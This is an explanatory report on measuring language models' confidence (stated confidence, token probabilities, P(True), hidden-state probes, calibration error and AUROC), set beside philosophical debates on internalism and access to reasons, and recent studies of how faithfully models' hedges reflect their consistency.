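# Internal Uncertainty and Stated Confidence in Language Models

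## How a language model's confidence can be measured

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its confidence in an answer is an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. Researchers can measure this confidence in several ways, which often give different estimates for the same answer.

In an invented example, a user asks a model a trivia question, and the model gives a wrong answer and says it is 95% sure. A researcher has recorded some of the numbers inside the model as it processed the question. She runs them through a small classifier that learned from earlier examples to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The classifier returns 0.2, which means the answer is probably wrong.

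Real cases tend to be less clear-cut. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-14B, a model that anyone can download. Asked which UK city was the first to become a European City of Culture, in 1990, the model answered York, with a confidence of 85 out of 100. The right answer is Glasgow. The classifier also leaned toward judging York correct, but less strongly, with a score of 0.665. Frontier models are also often confident in wrong answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs put their confidence above 80 on 120 of 167 wrong answers.

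### From text to hidden states and back

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position in the text, mixing in information only from earlier positions. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 5,120 numbers. A 20-token question therefore produces 800 hidden states, or about four million numbers, before the model begins its answer.

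To write the next token, the model takes the hidden state at the last layer and the last position and multiplies it by a large matrix. This gives one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its token probability. The program then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draw is. The program adds the new token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

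The model produces a stated "95%" through the same loop that produced "York". Nothing in this procedure forces the number to match the probability the model gave "York" when generating it, or the probability that York is correct. If the number carries information about correctness, that is because training happened to make it do so. The model also computes millions of numbers to produce each token but outputs only the token, so its hidden states can easily hold information that never appears in the text.

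### Five signals, from the output inwards

Researchers use "confidence" for several different measurements, five of which are relevant to this report. Tran (2026) warns in *Not One Belief* that numbers from papers that calibrate different measurements are not comparable.

Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is the confidence a model expresses in words or as a number. Some researchers ask for a number from 0 to 100. Others ask for a label such as "almost certain" and convert it to a number. They can ask along with the question or in a second turn, after the model has answered. Anyone who can chat with the model can obtain this measure, and for most people it is the only one available. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that reports 95% confidence in a diagnosis to a physician,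 when it gets that kind of diagnosis right 40% of the time.

Another way to measure confidence is to have the model choose whether to answer, instead of asking it for a number. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, offer a model one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above two thirds. A model that acts sensibly on its own confidence should therefore pass when that confidence is below two thirds, so its choice gives a rough measure of how confident it is.

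Agreement across repeated samples also needs nothing but output. The researcher asks the same question several times, with random draws switched on, and counts how often the same answer comes back. Suppose ten samples give Glasgow six times, York three times and Edinburgh once. Agreement on Glasgow is then 0.6. A common refinement, semantic entropy, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Washington" and "George Washington" count as one, and then measures the spread over the groups:

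H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is each group's share of the samples. The ten samples above give an entropy of about 0.90. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones about 2.30. A patient user could do this by hand in fresh chats, but in practice the method is a tool for developers. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that it takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer. The method can't detect errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has learned a popular misconception, it will repeat it in every sample, and the entropy will be 0.

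Token probability is the probability the model assigns to each piece of text, or token, it produces. Researchers read it from the distribution from which the program drew the token. Most answers run to several tokens, so researchers have to combine several probabilities into one score, and the score depends on the method they choose. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36, but products shrink as answers get longer, whether or not the answers get worse. Tran corrects for length by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and converting back, which gives 0.71 here. Another method uses only the lowest probability, 0.5. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, compute six such scores, including the average gap between the probabilities of the most probable token and the second most probable.

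All of these scores measure how likely a string of text was, which can differ from how likely it is to be true. A model may be quite sure of a fact and still spread its probability over several ways of phrasing it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to have models choose among lettered options, where each answer has exactly one short label. Developers can also read token probabilities only where the provider exposes them, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) points out that most deployed models do not expose them.

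P(True), introduced by Kadavath and colleagues, also uses token probabilities, but takes them from the model's judgement of its own answer. After the model answers a question, the researcher shows it the question again with its answer labelled as a "proposed answer", and asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The researcher then uses the probability of each letter, regardless of which one the model would write. If (A) has probability 0.54 and (B) has 0.36, with the rest on stray tokens, then P(True) is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. The details vary between studies. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) asks the True/False question in a fresh chat and averages over both orders of the options to cancel out any bias towards one letter. A related measure, P(IK), for "I know", is based on the question alone, before the model has answered.

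P(True) is the probability a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. It differs from stated confidence, although both come from asking the model. A model might write "True" after every answer it gives, with a probability of 0.99 in some cases and 0.55 in others, and only someone with access to the token probabilities would see the difference. Kadavath and colleagues caution that a model typically has no explicit way to tell text it wrote from text someone else supplied. When P(True) is measured on a model's own answer, the model may therefore be judging that answer much as it would judge someone else's.

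A probe goes furthest in. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, here correctness, from hidden states. They collect questions with known answers, let the model answer them, and mark each answer right or wrong. For each answer they also save the hidden state at one chosen layer and position. Then they fit a formula, usually logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

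Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated chance that the answer is right. The probe returns 0.5 when w·h + b equals 0, and 0.2 when it equals −1.39, as in the invented case. The language model does not change at any stage. Finally, the researchers test the probe on questions they did not use to fit it.

The layer and position a probe reads determine what it can detect. Xi and colleagues fitted their probe to answers to 10,000 trivia questions, reading the hidden state just before the answer begins, at layer 24 of 40 in Qwen3-14B. Since information flows only forwards through the text, that state can reflect the question and any reasoning the model has written, but not the wording of an answer it has yet to write. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, instead read the hidden state at the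 tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut, where it can also reflect the particular answer.

Computing a model's hidden states requires its weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this for an open-weight model, but only the company that built a closed model can do it, since an interface that returns only text doesn't include hidden states. As a result, outsiders can study stated confidence in the strongest commercial models, but most of their published work on probes concerns open models of modest size.

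A probe also relies on a large set of the model's own answers, marked as correct or incorrect, which the model may never have had. The researchers supply the rule that turns the model's hidden states into a probability.

### Calibration error and AUROC

There are two quite different ways for a confidence signal to be good. The first is calibration: among answers with a confidence of 70%, about 70% should be right. To measure it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or simply calibration error:

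ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Zero is best.

The second virtue is ranking, which means that right answers should score higher than wrong ones, whatever the actual numbers. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting as half a win. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

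A small example pulls the two apart. A model answers ten questions, says 95% every time, and gets six right. All ten answers fall into one bin, where average confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 0.60, so the calibration error is 0.35. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 possible pairs. Every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Now let a probe score the same ten answers and place all six right ones above all four wrong ones. It wins all 24 bets, and its AUROC is 1. (Had one wrong answer outscored one right answer, it would have won 23 of 24, or 0.96.)

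The probe's AUROC doesn't determine its calibration error, because AUROC depends only on the order of the probe's scores, while calibration error depends on their values. The table shows two possible probes and a second model that has learned to state 60% confidence every time.

| Scores on ten answers, six of them right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on every answer | 0.35 | 0.5 |
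| 0.60 on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 on the right answers, 0.35 on the wrong ones | 0.47 | 1 |
| 0.90 on the right answers, 0.10 on the wrong ones | 0.10 | 1 |

The second row is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust because it gives them all the same confidence. Ghosh and colleagues compare this kind of signal to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average. The third row has the worst calibration in the table, yet it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Its calibration is also much easier to fix than the second row's lack of ranking, which no rescaling can change. With a set of marked answers, a researcher can move 0.45 and 0.35 towards 1 and 0 while keeping their order, although Xi and colleagues found that this sort of correction to stated confidence worked poorly on new sets of questions. *Small Vision-Language Models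 Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a nearly constant signal in one small model, whose average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 however badly the researchers degraded its images.

Calibration error depends on how predictions are binned. Xi and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of predictions, so figures from the two papers are not strictly comparable. Small samples also inflate calibration error. One of Xi and colleagues' probes had an error of 0.015 on a full pool of 10,000 answers and 0.036 on a random 500 of them. A confidence score can achieve a high AUROC just by being lower on hard questions. For example, if a model fails most questions about obscure villages, a signal that merely drops whenever a village is mentioned will rank its answers fairly well. Some researchers therefore also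 compute AUROC within questions, comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant.

### Two questions about the gap

If a probe ranks a model's answers well and the model's stated confidence does not, two questions must be answered before concluding that the model knew it was wrong and failed to say so. The first is what the internal signal represents. It correlates with correctness, but it might be an assessment of the answer, a mark of how hard the question is, or something else that tends to accompany right answers. The second is whether the model has access to the signal, in the sense that matters to philosophers who hold that what justifies a belief must be available to the believer. A researcher with the weights and 10,000 answers marked right or wrong can detect the signal, but that does not show that the model can use it when stating a confidence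 or deciding whether to stand by an answer.

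## What internalists mean by access

In the theory of knowledge, a justified belief is one that a person holds reasonably, whether or not it turns out to be true. A juror who follows strong but misleading evidence, for example, can be justified in believing something false. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be internal to the believer, and externalists deny this. The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. For a reliabilist, a belief is justified if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer knows nothing about that process.

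Many internalists explain "internal" in terms of access, meaning that a reason counts only if the believer can get at it. They mean different things by access, and the differences matter for anyone who carries information but cannot report it.

### Why reasons should be available on reflection

Roderick Chisholm, an influential twentieth-century internalist, presupposed that when we know something we can also know what our grounds for it are. He later described a stronger assumption. In a 1988 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, he wrote that an internalist assumes he can work out, "merely by reflecting upon his own conscious state", principles for determining whether he is justified in holding any belief he might hold. Reflection here means noticing what is in your own mind and reasoning from it,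 without observing the world, asking anyone or measuring anything.

One motive for such a strong demand is the idea that people have intellectual duties. *Access Externalism* (Gibbons, 2006) lists Chisholm among the philosophers who argue this way. If you ought to believe only what your evidence supports, you must be able to tell what it supports, because nobody can have a duty that they have no way of meeting. The argument has two weak points. People do not seem to choose their beliefs as they choose their actions, so it is unclear whether they have duties about what to believe. Some duties also seem to bind people who can't tell that they apply, since a person who should not go to bed angry may be angry without realising it.

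Laurence BonJour relied more on examples. He was arguing against David Armstrong's theory that some basic beliefs are justified because a law of nature ties them to the facts, as it ties a good thermometer's reading to the temperature. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, goes through the cases in BonJour's 1985 book. Samantha, Casper and Maud each have a reliable power of clairvoyance, through which each comes to believe that the US President is in New York. But Samantha has evidence that he is somewhere else, Casper has tested his power many times without confirming it, and Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that no such power exists. All three seem unreasonable. An externalist can agree and add the requirement that a believer have no good reason to think the belief false or its source unreliable.

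BonJour designed Norman to meet that extra condition. Norman's clairvoyance is completely reliable in normal circumstances, but he has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the President is in New York, and he has no other evidence on the matter. BonJour still judges the belief unjustified. If Norman reflected on it, as BonJour thinks he has a duty to do, he would find no reason to think he has any way of knowing where the President is. An observer who knew about Norman's power could use his beliefs to locate the President, much as one uses a thermometer to find the temperature, but Norman could not do that himself. BonJour also imagines that Norman has formed a belief in the ordinary way that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet on one of the two beliefs, it would be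 rational for him to choose the second.

Not everyone shares this verdict. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that it rests on a questionable idea of rationality and responsibility. Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, points to our sense of posture. People can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart, thanks to receptors in muscles and joints that most of them have never heard of, and nobody thinks them irresponsible for believing it. Amia Srinivasan describes Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who comes away from a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist, though she can't recall anything he did that would show it. He is racist, and she unconsciously picked up subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks Nour's belief is justified and counts as knowledge.

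Unlike Norman, the people in these examples have some reason to trust their impressions, even if they can't name the source. Nour has spent her life reading other people's manner, and anyone can check their posture by looking down. An internalist can therefore accept Nour's belief and keep the verdict on Norman, but only if they don't require her to say which cues convinced her.

### Accessibilism and mentalism

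In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) separated two views that philosophers had tended to conflate. Accessibilists hold that justification depends on things to which the believer has some special access. Mentalists hold that it depends on the believer's mental states, which include stored memories and dispositions as well as conscious experiences. Mentalism implies that if two possible people are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for both, and to the same degree. A reliabilist would reject this because the same ways of forming beliefs might be more reliable in one person's world than in the other's.

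Feldman and Conee are mentalists, and they argue from pairs of cases. In one pair, Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned hotel lobby and believe, from yesterday's newspaper, that today is very warm. Bob then steps outside and feels the heat. His belief is now better justified than Ray's, although the weather has not changed, because the warmth has registered in his mind. In another pair, Hilary is a brain in a vat who falsely remembers eating oatmeal yesterday. His belief is false in both cases, but it is well justified if the memory is vivid and ordinary and poorly justified if the memory is faint and strikes him as odd. In every pair, a mental difference accounts for the difference in justification. Feldman and Conee grant that the cases support internalism but do not prove it, since there may be exceptions that nobody has thought of.

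Smithies points out in *Access Internalism and the Extended Mind* that neither mentalism nor accessibilism implies the other. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that people can become aware of some mental states only through medical procedures. A mentalist can count these states as justifiers, but an accessibilist who requires access by reflection cannot. Accessibilism is also possible without mentalism if people have the right sort of access to facts outside their minds, as Gibbons believes they do.

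### What kind of access

Accessibilists usually require that a person could become aware of her reasons for a belief by reflecting. Few require her to be aware of them at the time, because people would then know very little. A woman who learned at school that Illinois was Abraham Lincoln's home state still knows it when she is not thinking of her teacher or of how dependable her memory is. Even the usual requirement is too strict if it covers every reason. In an emergency, a person forms many justified beliefs almost at once, from cues that she has no time to notice and could not list afterwards. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats access to some essential part of the justification as a more realistic condition.

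It is harder to decide what a person must have access to. *The Problem with Trusting Unfamiliar Faculties* (Egeland, 2020) describes Johnny, who remembers a trustworthy geography teacher telling him that Reykjavik is the capital of Iceland. Johnny can call up the memory, but he can't see that it has any bearing on what the capital is. Egeland concludes that Johnny has no justification for believing that it is Reykjavik. An accessibilist of this kind holds that a person needs access both to the reason and to the fact that it supports the belief.

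William Alston required less, in a view he named "internalist externalism". The reason must be accessible, but the reliable connection that makes it a good reason need not be. Alston also described a difficulty with requiring only this much. Someone who always knows what she is experiencing, but can't tell which beliefs about her surroundings those experiences support, can't use them to regulate her beliefs. Feldman and Conee don't see this as a reason to require more. They hold that a reason can support a belief, and so help to explain why it is justified, even if the believer makes no mental use of the fact that it does. They allow that people often need linking information. When an expert and a novice get the same good look at a woodpecker, only the expert is justified in believing that it is one, because only the expert knows what woodpeckers look like, which is information about birds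 rather than about justification.

The strongest position on this point is Smithies's, and it depends on a distinction. Having justification to believe something is different from believing it justifiably. You may have read evidence that plainly shows a defendant to be guilty and drawn no conclusion, or you may have concluded that he is guilty because you dislike his face. In both cases you have justification for a belief that you don't justifiably hold. Philosophers call the first status propositional justification and the second doxastic justification. If Jp stands for "I have justification to believe p", Smithies defines accessibilism as:

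Jp ↔ JJp

Smithies argues that you have justification to believe something exactly when you have justification to believe that you have it, because any exception could give you justification to believe something absurd. Suppose you have justification to believe that it is raining, but none to believe that you have such justification. Smithies assumes that you then have justification either to deny that you have it or to suspend judgement. So you could have justification to believe "it is raining, but I have no justification to believe that it is", or "it is raining, but it is an open question whether I have justification to believe it". Both are absurd, much like G. E. Moore's "it is raining, but I don't believe it". Now suppose instead that you have justification to believe that you have justification to believe it is raining, but you don't have it. You could then have justification to believe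 "I have justification to believe that it is raining, but it isn't", or "I have justification to believe that it is raining, but it is an open question whether it is", which are also absurd. Critics can reject the assumption that lacking justification for a belief always means having justification to deny it or suspend judgement.

The formula applies only to propositional justification. Egeland shows why with Jonathan Schaffer's thought experiment of the debasing demon. The demon makes you believe things through wishful thinking or blind guessing, while leaving you with the impression that you followed the evidence. You may have excellent reasons and be able to reach all of them by reflection, but you can't tell by reflection whether your belief is based on them.

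Access also depends on how a person gets the information. Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up the address of the Museum of Modern Art and walks to 53rd Street. Inga goes there from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Smithies rejects this because Otto gets the address by perception and Inga gets hers by introspection. The two methods can be equally reliable, but Smithies treats only errors of introspection as failures of rationality. If Otto misreads a smudged page, he has had an illusion, which can happen to a perfectly rational person. If Inga has the address in memory but concludes that she has no belief about it, she is irrational because her beliefs conflict.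 Being inside the skull is not what matters for Smithies, since a person could perceive states of her own brain, or learn about her own beliefs from a therapist, without introspecting.

Gibbons allows any route of access, provided it is short enough. In his example, he is chopping mushrooms for an omelette, confident that there is cream cheese, while a note in plain sight on the refrigerator door says there is none. He had checked the night before, and everything he could find by introspection supports his belief. But he should have seen the note, so Gibbons concludes that the belief is not justified. If there had been cream cheese and no note, the same belief in the same state of mind would have been justified. Smithies replies that "should" has two senses. Gibbons should believe what his evidence supports, which is that there is cream cheese, and he should also have gathered better evidence.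 Internalism, as Smithies understands it, concerns only the first sense.

If potential access is enough, there is also the question of how much effort it may take. Gibbons limits it to what a person is "in a position to know", meaning what she could find out without significantly changing her situation. This includes the colour of the walls around you, even if you have to look up, but not an obscure fact about spiders in a library book. He concedes that "significantly" is vague. Feldman and Conee leave the matter open and suggest that a reason may provide more justification the more easily a person can access it. They do not require a believer to be able to put her reasons into words or persuade others with them, and they would not count a theory with that requirement as internalist. Smithies goes furthest in separating justification from ability. He thinks a person may have justification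 for believing something even if she is too tired, distracted or dense to believe it.

### Stored beliefs and forgotten evidence

Goldman's "Internalism Exposed" (1999) argues that if only what is conscious can justify a belief, nearly all of a person's beliefs are unjustified, because at any moment she is thinking about almost none of the things she knows.

Richard Feldman had accepted something close to this in "Having Evidence" (1988). In his main example, which Smithies retells, a friend named Jones assures you that you can manage the hike to Precarious Peak, and you believe him. In one version, you have information in memory that Jones overestimates your abilities, but it doesn't come to mind. In the other, a guidebook in your pocket describes the hike as suitable only for experts. Feldman holds that you don't have the contrary evidence in either case, although a better inquirer would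 have searched their memory or checked the guidebook. On his view, you know things you aren't thinking about only in the sense that you would know them if they came to mind.

Smithies objects that this makes knowledge too easy in one way and too hard in another. You would know that you were thinking about rhubarb if the thought occurred to you, but that doesn't mean you know it now. Feldman's view also leaves out background knowledge. An expert and a novice who see the same scarlet tanager have the same visual experience and may feel equally certain of what it is, but only the expert knows. She knows because of what she has learned about tanagers, which she need not be thinking about at the time.

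By 2001, Feldman and Conee were offering internalists two options. They can keep the rule that only conscious evidence justifies beliefs in the basic sense, and say that stored beliefs have stored justifications. Or they can let memories justify beliefs directly, whether or not anyone is thinking of them. Goldman's objection involves a train passenger who has just woken up and still has his eyes closed. He is disposed to have experiences that would justify beliefs about the landscape, since he need only open his eyes, but Goldman holds that he is not yet justified in believing anything about its details. Feldman and Conee answer that a memory is evidence the passenger already has, while his ability to open his eyes is only a potential to acquire evidence. This seems right, and it applies more generally to any information that someone could easily get but does not yet have.

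Forgotten evidence is a harder case for internalists. In Goldman's example, Sally read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy. She still believes it but no longer remembers the article. Feldman and Conee suggest that her belief may be justified by the vividness of her recollection, or by the background evidence, which most adults have, that vegetables are widely reported to be healthy and that their own memory is usually right. Goldman then changes the story so that she read it in the *National Inquirer*, which he takes to be unreliable. Sally's present state of mind is the same, so an internalist must give the same verdict on whether her belief is justified. Feldman and Conee accept that it is justified, but say it is not knowledge because it is true only by accident. They argue that if she also believed peas are healthy because she had read it in the *Times*, and had forgotten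 both sources, it would be unreasonable for her to give up one belief and keep the other.

The reply is persuasive about what Sally should now do, but it oddly implies that a belief can become justified when its holder forgets how poor its source was. Feldman and Conee explain that forgetting removes a reason for doubt, and that Sally's general trust in her memory then supports the belief. An externalist will say that forgetting does not change the belief's history.

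### Bergmann's dilemma

The externalist Michael Bergmann used the Norman case to argue against internalists in *Justification Without Awareness* (2006). He starts from what the case is supposed to show, which is that a person who is unaware of what supports her belief can't tell it from a stray hunch, so from her perspective its truth is an accident. He then asks what kind of awareness would solve this problem.

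If access requires strong awareness, the believer must see some reason as supporting her belief. Suppose this means having a further justified belief. Then her belief B₁ is justified only if she has a justified belief B₂ that something supports B₁, B₂ is justified only if she has a justified belief B₃ that something supports B₂, and so on without end. Requiring only that she be able to form these beliefs doesn't help, because no finite mind could form an endless series of them, each more complicated than the last.

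Weak awareness avoids the regress because it requires only that the believer be aware of something that in fact supports her belief, whether or not she sees its relevance. But suppose a faint tingling accompanies each of Norman's clairvoyant beliefs and no others. He is aware of the tingling, and it is an excellent sign that he is right. He has no idea that it has anything to do with the truth, so his belief is still a hunch to him. If weak awareness were enough, Norman would be justified, and the internalist would lose the main reason for requiring awareness.

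In *Why Justification Matters*, Smithies replies by distinguishing having justification from believing justifiably. His formula does generate an infinite series, since Jp implies JJp, which implies JJJp. But the series is harmless, because a person can have justification to believe each member without believing any of them. Norman has no justification to believe that he has justification for his belief about the President, so he has none for the belief itself. The formula alone does not yield this verdict, because it would hold equally well if Norman had justification at every level. The verdict depends on a further idea, which Smithies develops from Alston, that a justified belief is one that would survive ideal critical reflection.

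A drawback of this reply is that "access" no longer refers to anything a person can do. Because the reflection is idealised, infants and animals can have justification without any ability to reflect, and everyone has justification to believe every truth of mathematics, including those they could never grasp.

Feldman and Conee are mentalists who never required awareness, so they can say instead that Norman is unjustified because he has no evidence. They would still have to explain why his feeling of conviction is not evidence, since they suggested that Sally's might be. Their discussion of Sally suggests an answer. They doubt that even she would be justified if she had neither background information nor any reason to trust her memory, and Norman is in that position with his clairvoyance.

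### Four questions that evidence can answer

Observation can't settle these disputes, because the two sides agree about what happens to Norman but disagree about how to evaluate it. But their theories make justification depend on facts about the believer, and evidence can establish many of those facts, whether the believer is a person or any other system that processes information.

Internalists of every kind hold that information can count as a person's reason only if it is present in their mind. The landscape outside the train is not yet in the passenger's mind, and Sally's source is no longer in hers, so neither can count as a reason. An observer can check from outside whether the information is present, but finding it does not show that it is the right kind of mental state. Smithies, for example, excludes the low-level states in computational explanations of the mind from epistemic evaluation.

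A person's belief is justified only if she holds it because of her reasons. The debasing demon thought experiment shows that her own impression can't settle whether she does. The natural test of whether a system uses a piece of information is to change the information and see whether the system's belief changes too.

One test of access is whether the system can report its reason. A report is the usual, though imperfect, sign that someone has reached a reason by reflection. A person can have reasons that she can't put into words, and she can repeat what a therapist told her about her own mind without having examined it herself.

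Access can mean that a system has a better route to the information than an observer has. Inga can recall the address, while her friend has to ask. Brie Gertler points out that Otto's friend can find out what Otto is supposed to believe just as Otto does, by reading the notebook. Norman is worse off than an observer, because an observer could know about his clairvoyance and he doesn't.

The answers can differ for the same piece of information:

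| Information | Present? | Used? | Reportable? | Better route than an observer's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The address in Inga's memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The address in Otto's notebook | Only if the notebook is part of his mind | Yes | Yes, once he reads it | Disputed |
| The cues that Nour picked up | Yes | Yes | No | The story leaves it open |
| The reliability of Norman's clairvoyance | No | No | No | No |

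Internalists disagree only about Nour's row. A mentalist can count the cues among her reasons if they left traces in her mind. An accessibilist who requires that she be able to find her reasons by reflection has to justify her belief by something she can find that way, such as her experience that her impressions of people are usually right.

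## What models say when asked about their own knowledge

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones is to ask it. Kadavath and colleagues ran an influential early test of this in 2022 on four models from the AI company Anthropic, the largest of which had 52 billion weights. Most of the experiments used base models, which have learned only to continue text, not to act as assistants.

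On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced its accuracy and calibration, and the model chose the new option too rarely, even after 20 worked examples. A model can pick the best of four options by comparing them with each other, but to pick "none of the above" it has to judge whether each of the other options is true. It needs the same ability to judge an answer of its own.

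### P(True) and P(IK) in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues therefore switched to asking whether a single proposed answer was true or false. They had the models answer trivia questions, supply the last word of a passage, do arithmetic, solve maths word problems and write short programs, and then measured P(True) for each answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding them improved calibration but had much less effect on AUROC. It seems that the order of the scores already held most of the information about which answers were correct, and that the examples mainly helped the model match probabilities to that order.

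Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, especially on tasks with short answers. For example, a model that has written "Thomas Jefferson" twice and "James Monroe" once can compare the two answers when asked about Monroe. With this kind of help, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general, and the advantage grew with model size. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. One likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are, almost by definition, answers it finds plausible.

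To obtain P(IK), the estimated probability that the model knows the answer, the researchers drew 30 answers from the model for each trivia question and counted the correct ones. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small extra output that returned a single number after the model read the question, and trained it together with the whole model. They had also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments on new kinds of task showed no major gains. Because P(IK) comes from the added output and not from the model's written answer, it has more in common with a probe than with stated confidence, except that the training also changes the model.

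On new trivia questions, P(IK) ranked well and was very well calibrated. Its performance on other tasks was uneven, as these AUROC figures for the largest model show:

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, passages and programs |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Short programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
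| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On new tasks, the model's confidence scores were better at ranking questions by whether it could answer them than at matching its actual success rate. After training on trivia alone, it gave uniformly low scores to the passages, including those it could complete. However, P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer, rose when the researchers added a document containing the answer, although they had trained the model only on questions without documents. Kadavath and colleagues note that the model could be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found each slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

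### Stated confidence in current models

Kadavath and colleagues hoped eventually to train models that express calibrated confidence in ordinary conversation. Assistants still do not do this reliably. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on questions from ten datasets. Unless told to express uncertainty, the models often expressed none, and their wording was close to fully decisive even when repeated samples showed that they were very unsure. When models state their confidence as a number, it also tends to be near the top of the scale, as with the frontier models that put their confidence above 80 on most of their wrong answers.

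Part of the cause may be the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. The models' token probabilities on multiple-choice questions had become far too extreme. Dividing the scores by 2.5 before the softmax step largely fixed this on three tests, so the training had exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them. In a choice between two options, that division turns a probability of 0.95 into about 0.76.

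A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) plots published results for leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions. Most of the models rarely declined and made many errors. Models that declined more made fewer errors when they answered, but also declined questions they would have answered correctly.

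Developers therefore have a reason to tolerate guesses. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by declining whenever its confidence is low, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%. Published AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between those two values. Yona and colleagues conclude that models should give uncertain answers and say how uncertain they are, because users can still make use of a hedged guess. For this to work, the hedges have to be informative about whether the answer is right.

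### Whether hedges match a model's consistency

Liu and colleagues measured this with a faithfulness score, which compares how decisively a model words a claim with how consistently it makes the claim. They draw 20 more responses to the same question and have a second model judge whether each one supports the claim. The share that do is the model's consistency. The second model also rates the decisiveness of the wording from 0 to 1, with a flat assertion at the top. For a response that makes N claims, the score is:

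F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − consistency|

Suppose a model says without hedging that York was the UK's first European City of Culture, but only eight of its 20 further responses agree. Decisiveness is 1, consistency is 0.4, and the score is 0.4. If the model had written "it may have been York", and the second model had rated that wording at 0.5, the score would have been 0.9. York is wrong in both cases, but the score measures only whether the wording fits the model's behaviour.

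*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) scores a whole dataset by sorting responses into ten bands of consistency and weighting each band equally, so that a large number of easy questions can't dominate the score. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, so each response's score equals its consistency, and the average across the scale is 0.5. The paper accordingly gives 0.5 as the baseline for wording that is unrelated to consistency.

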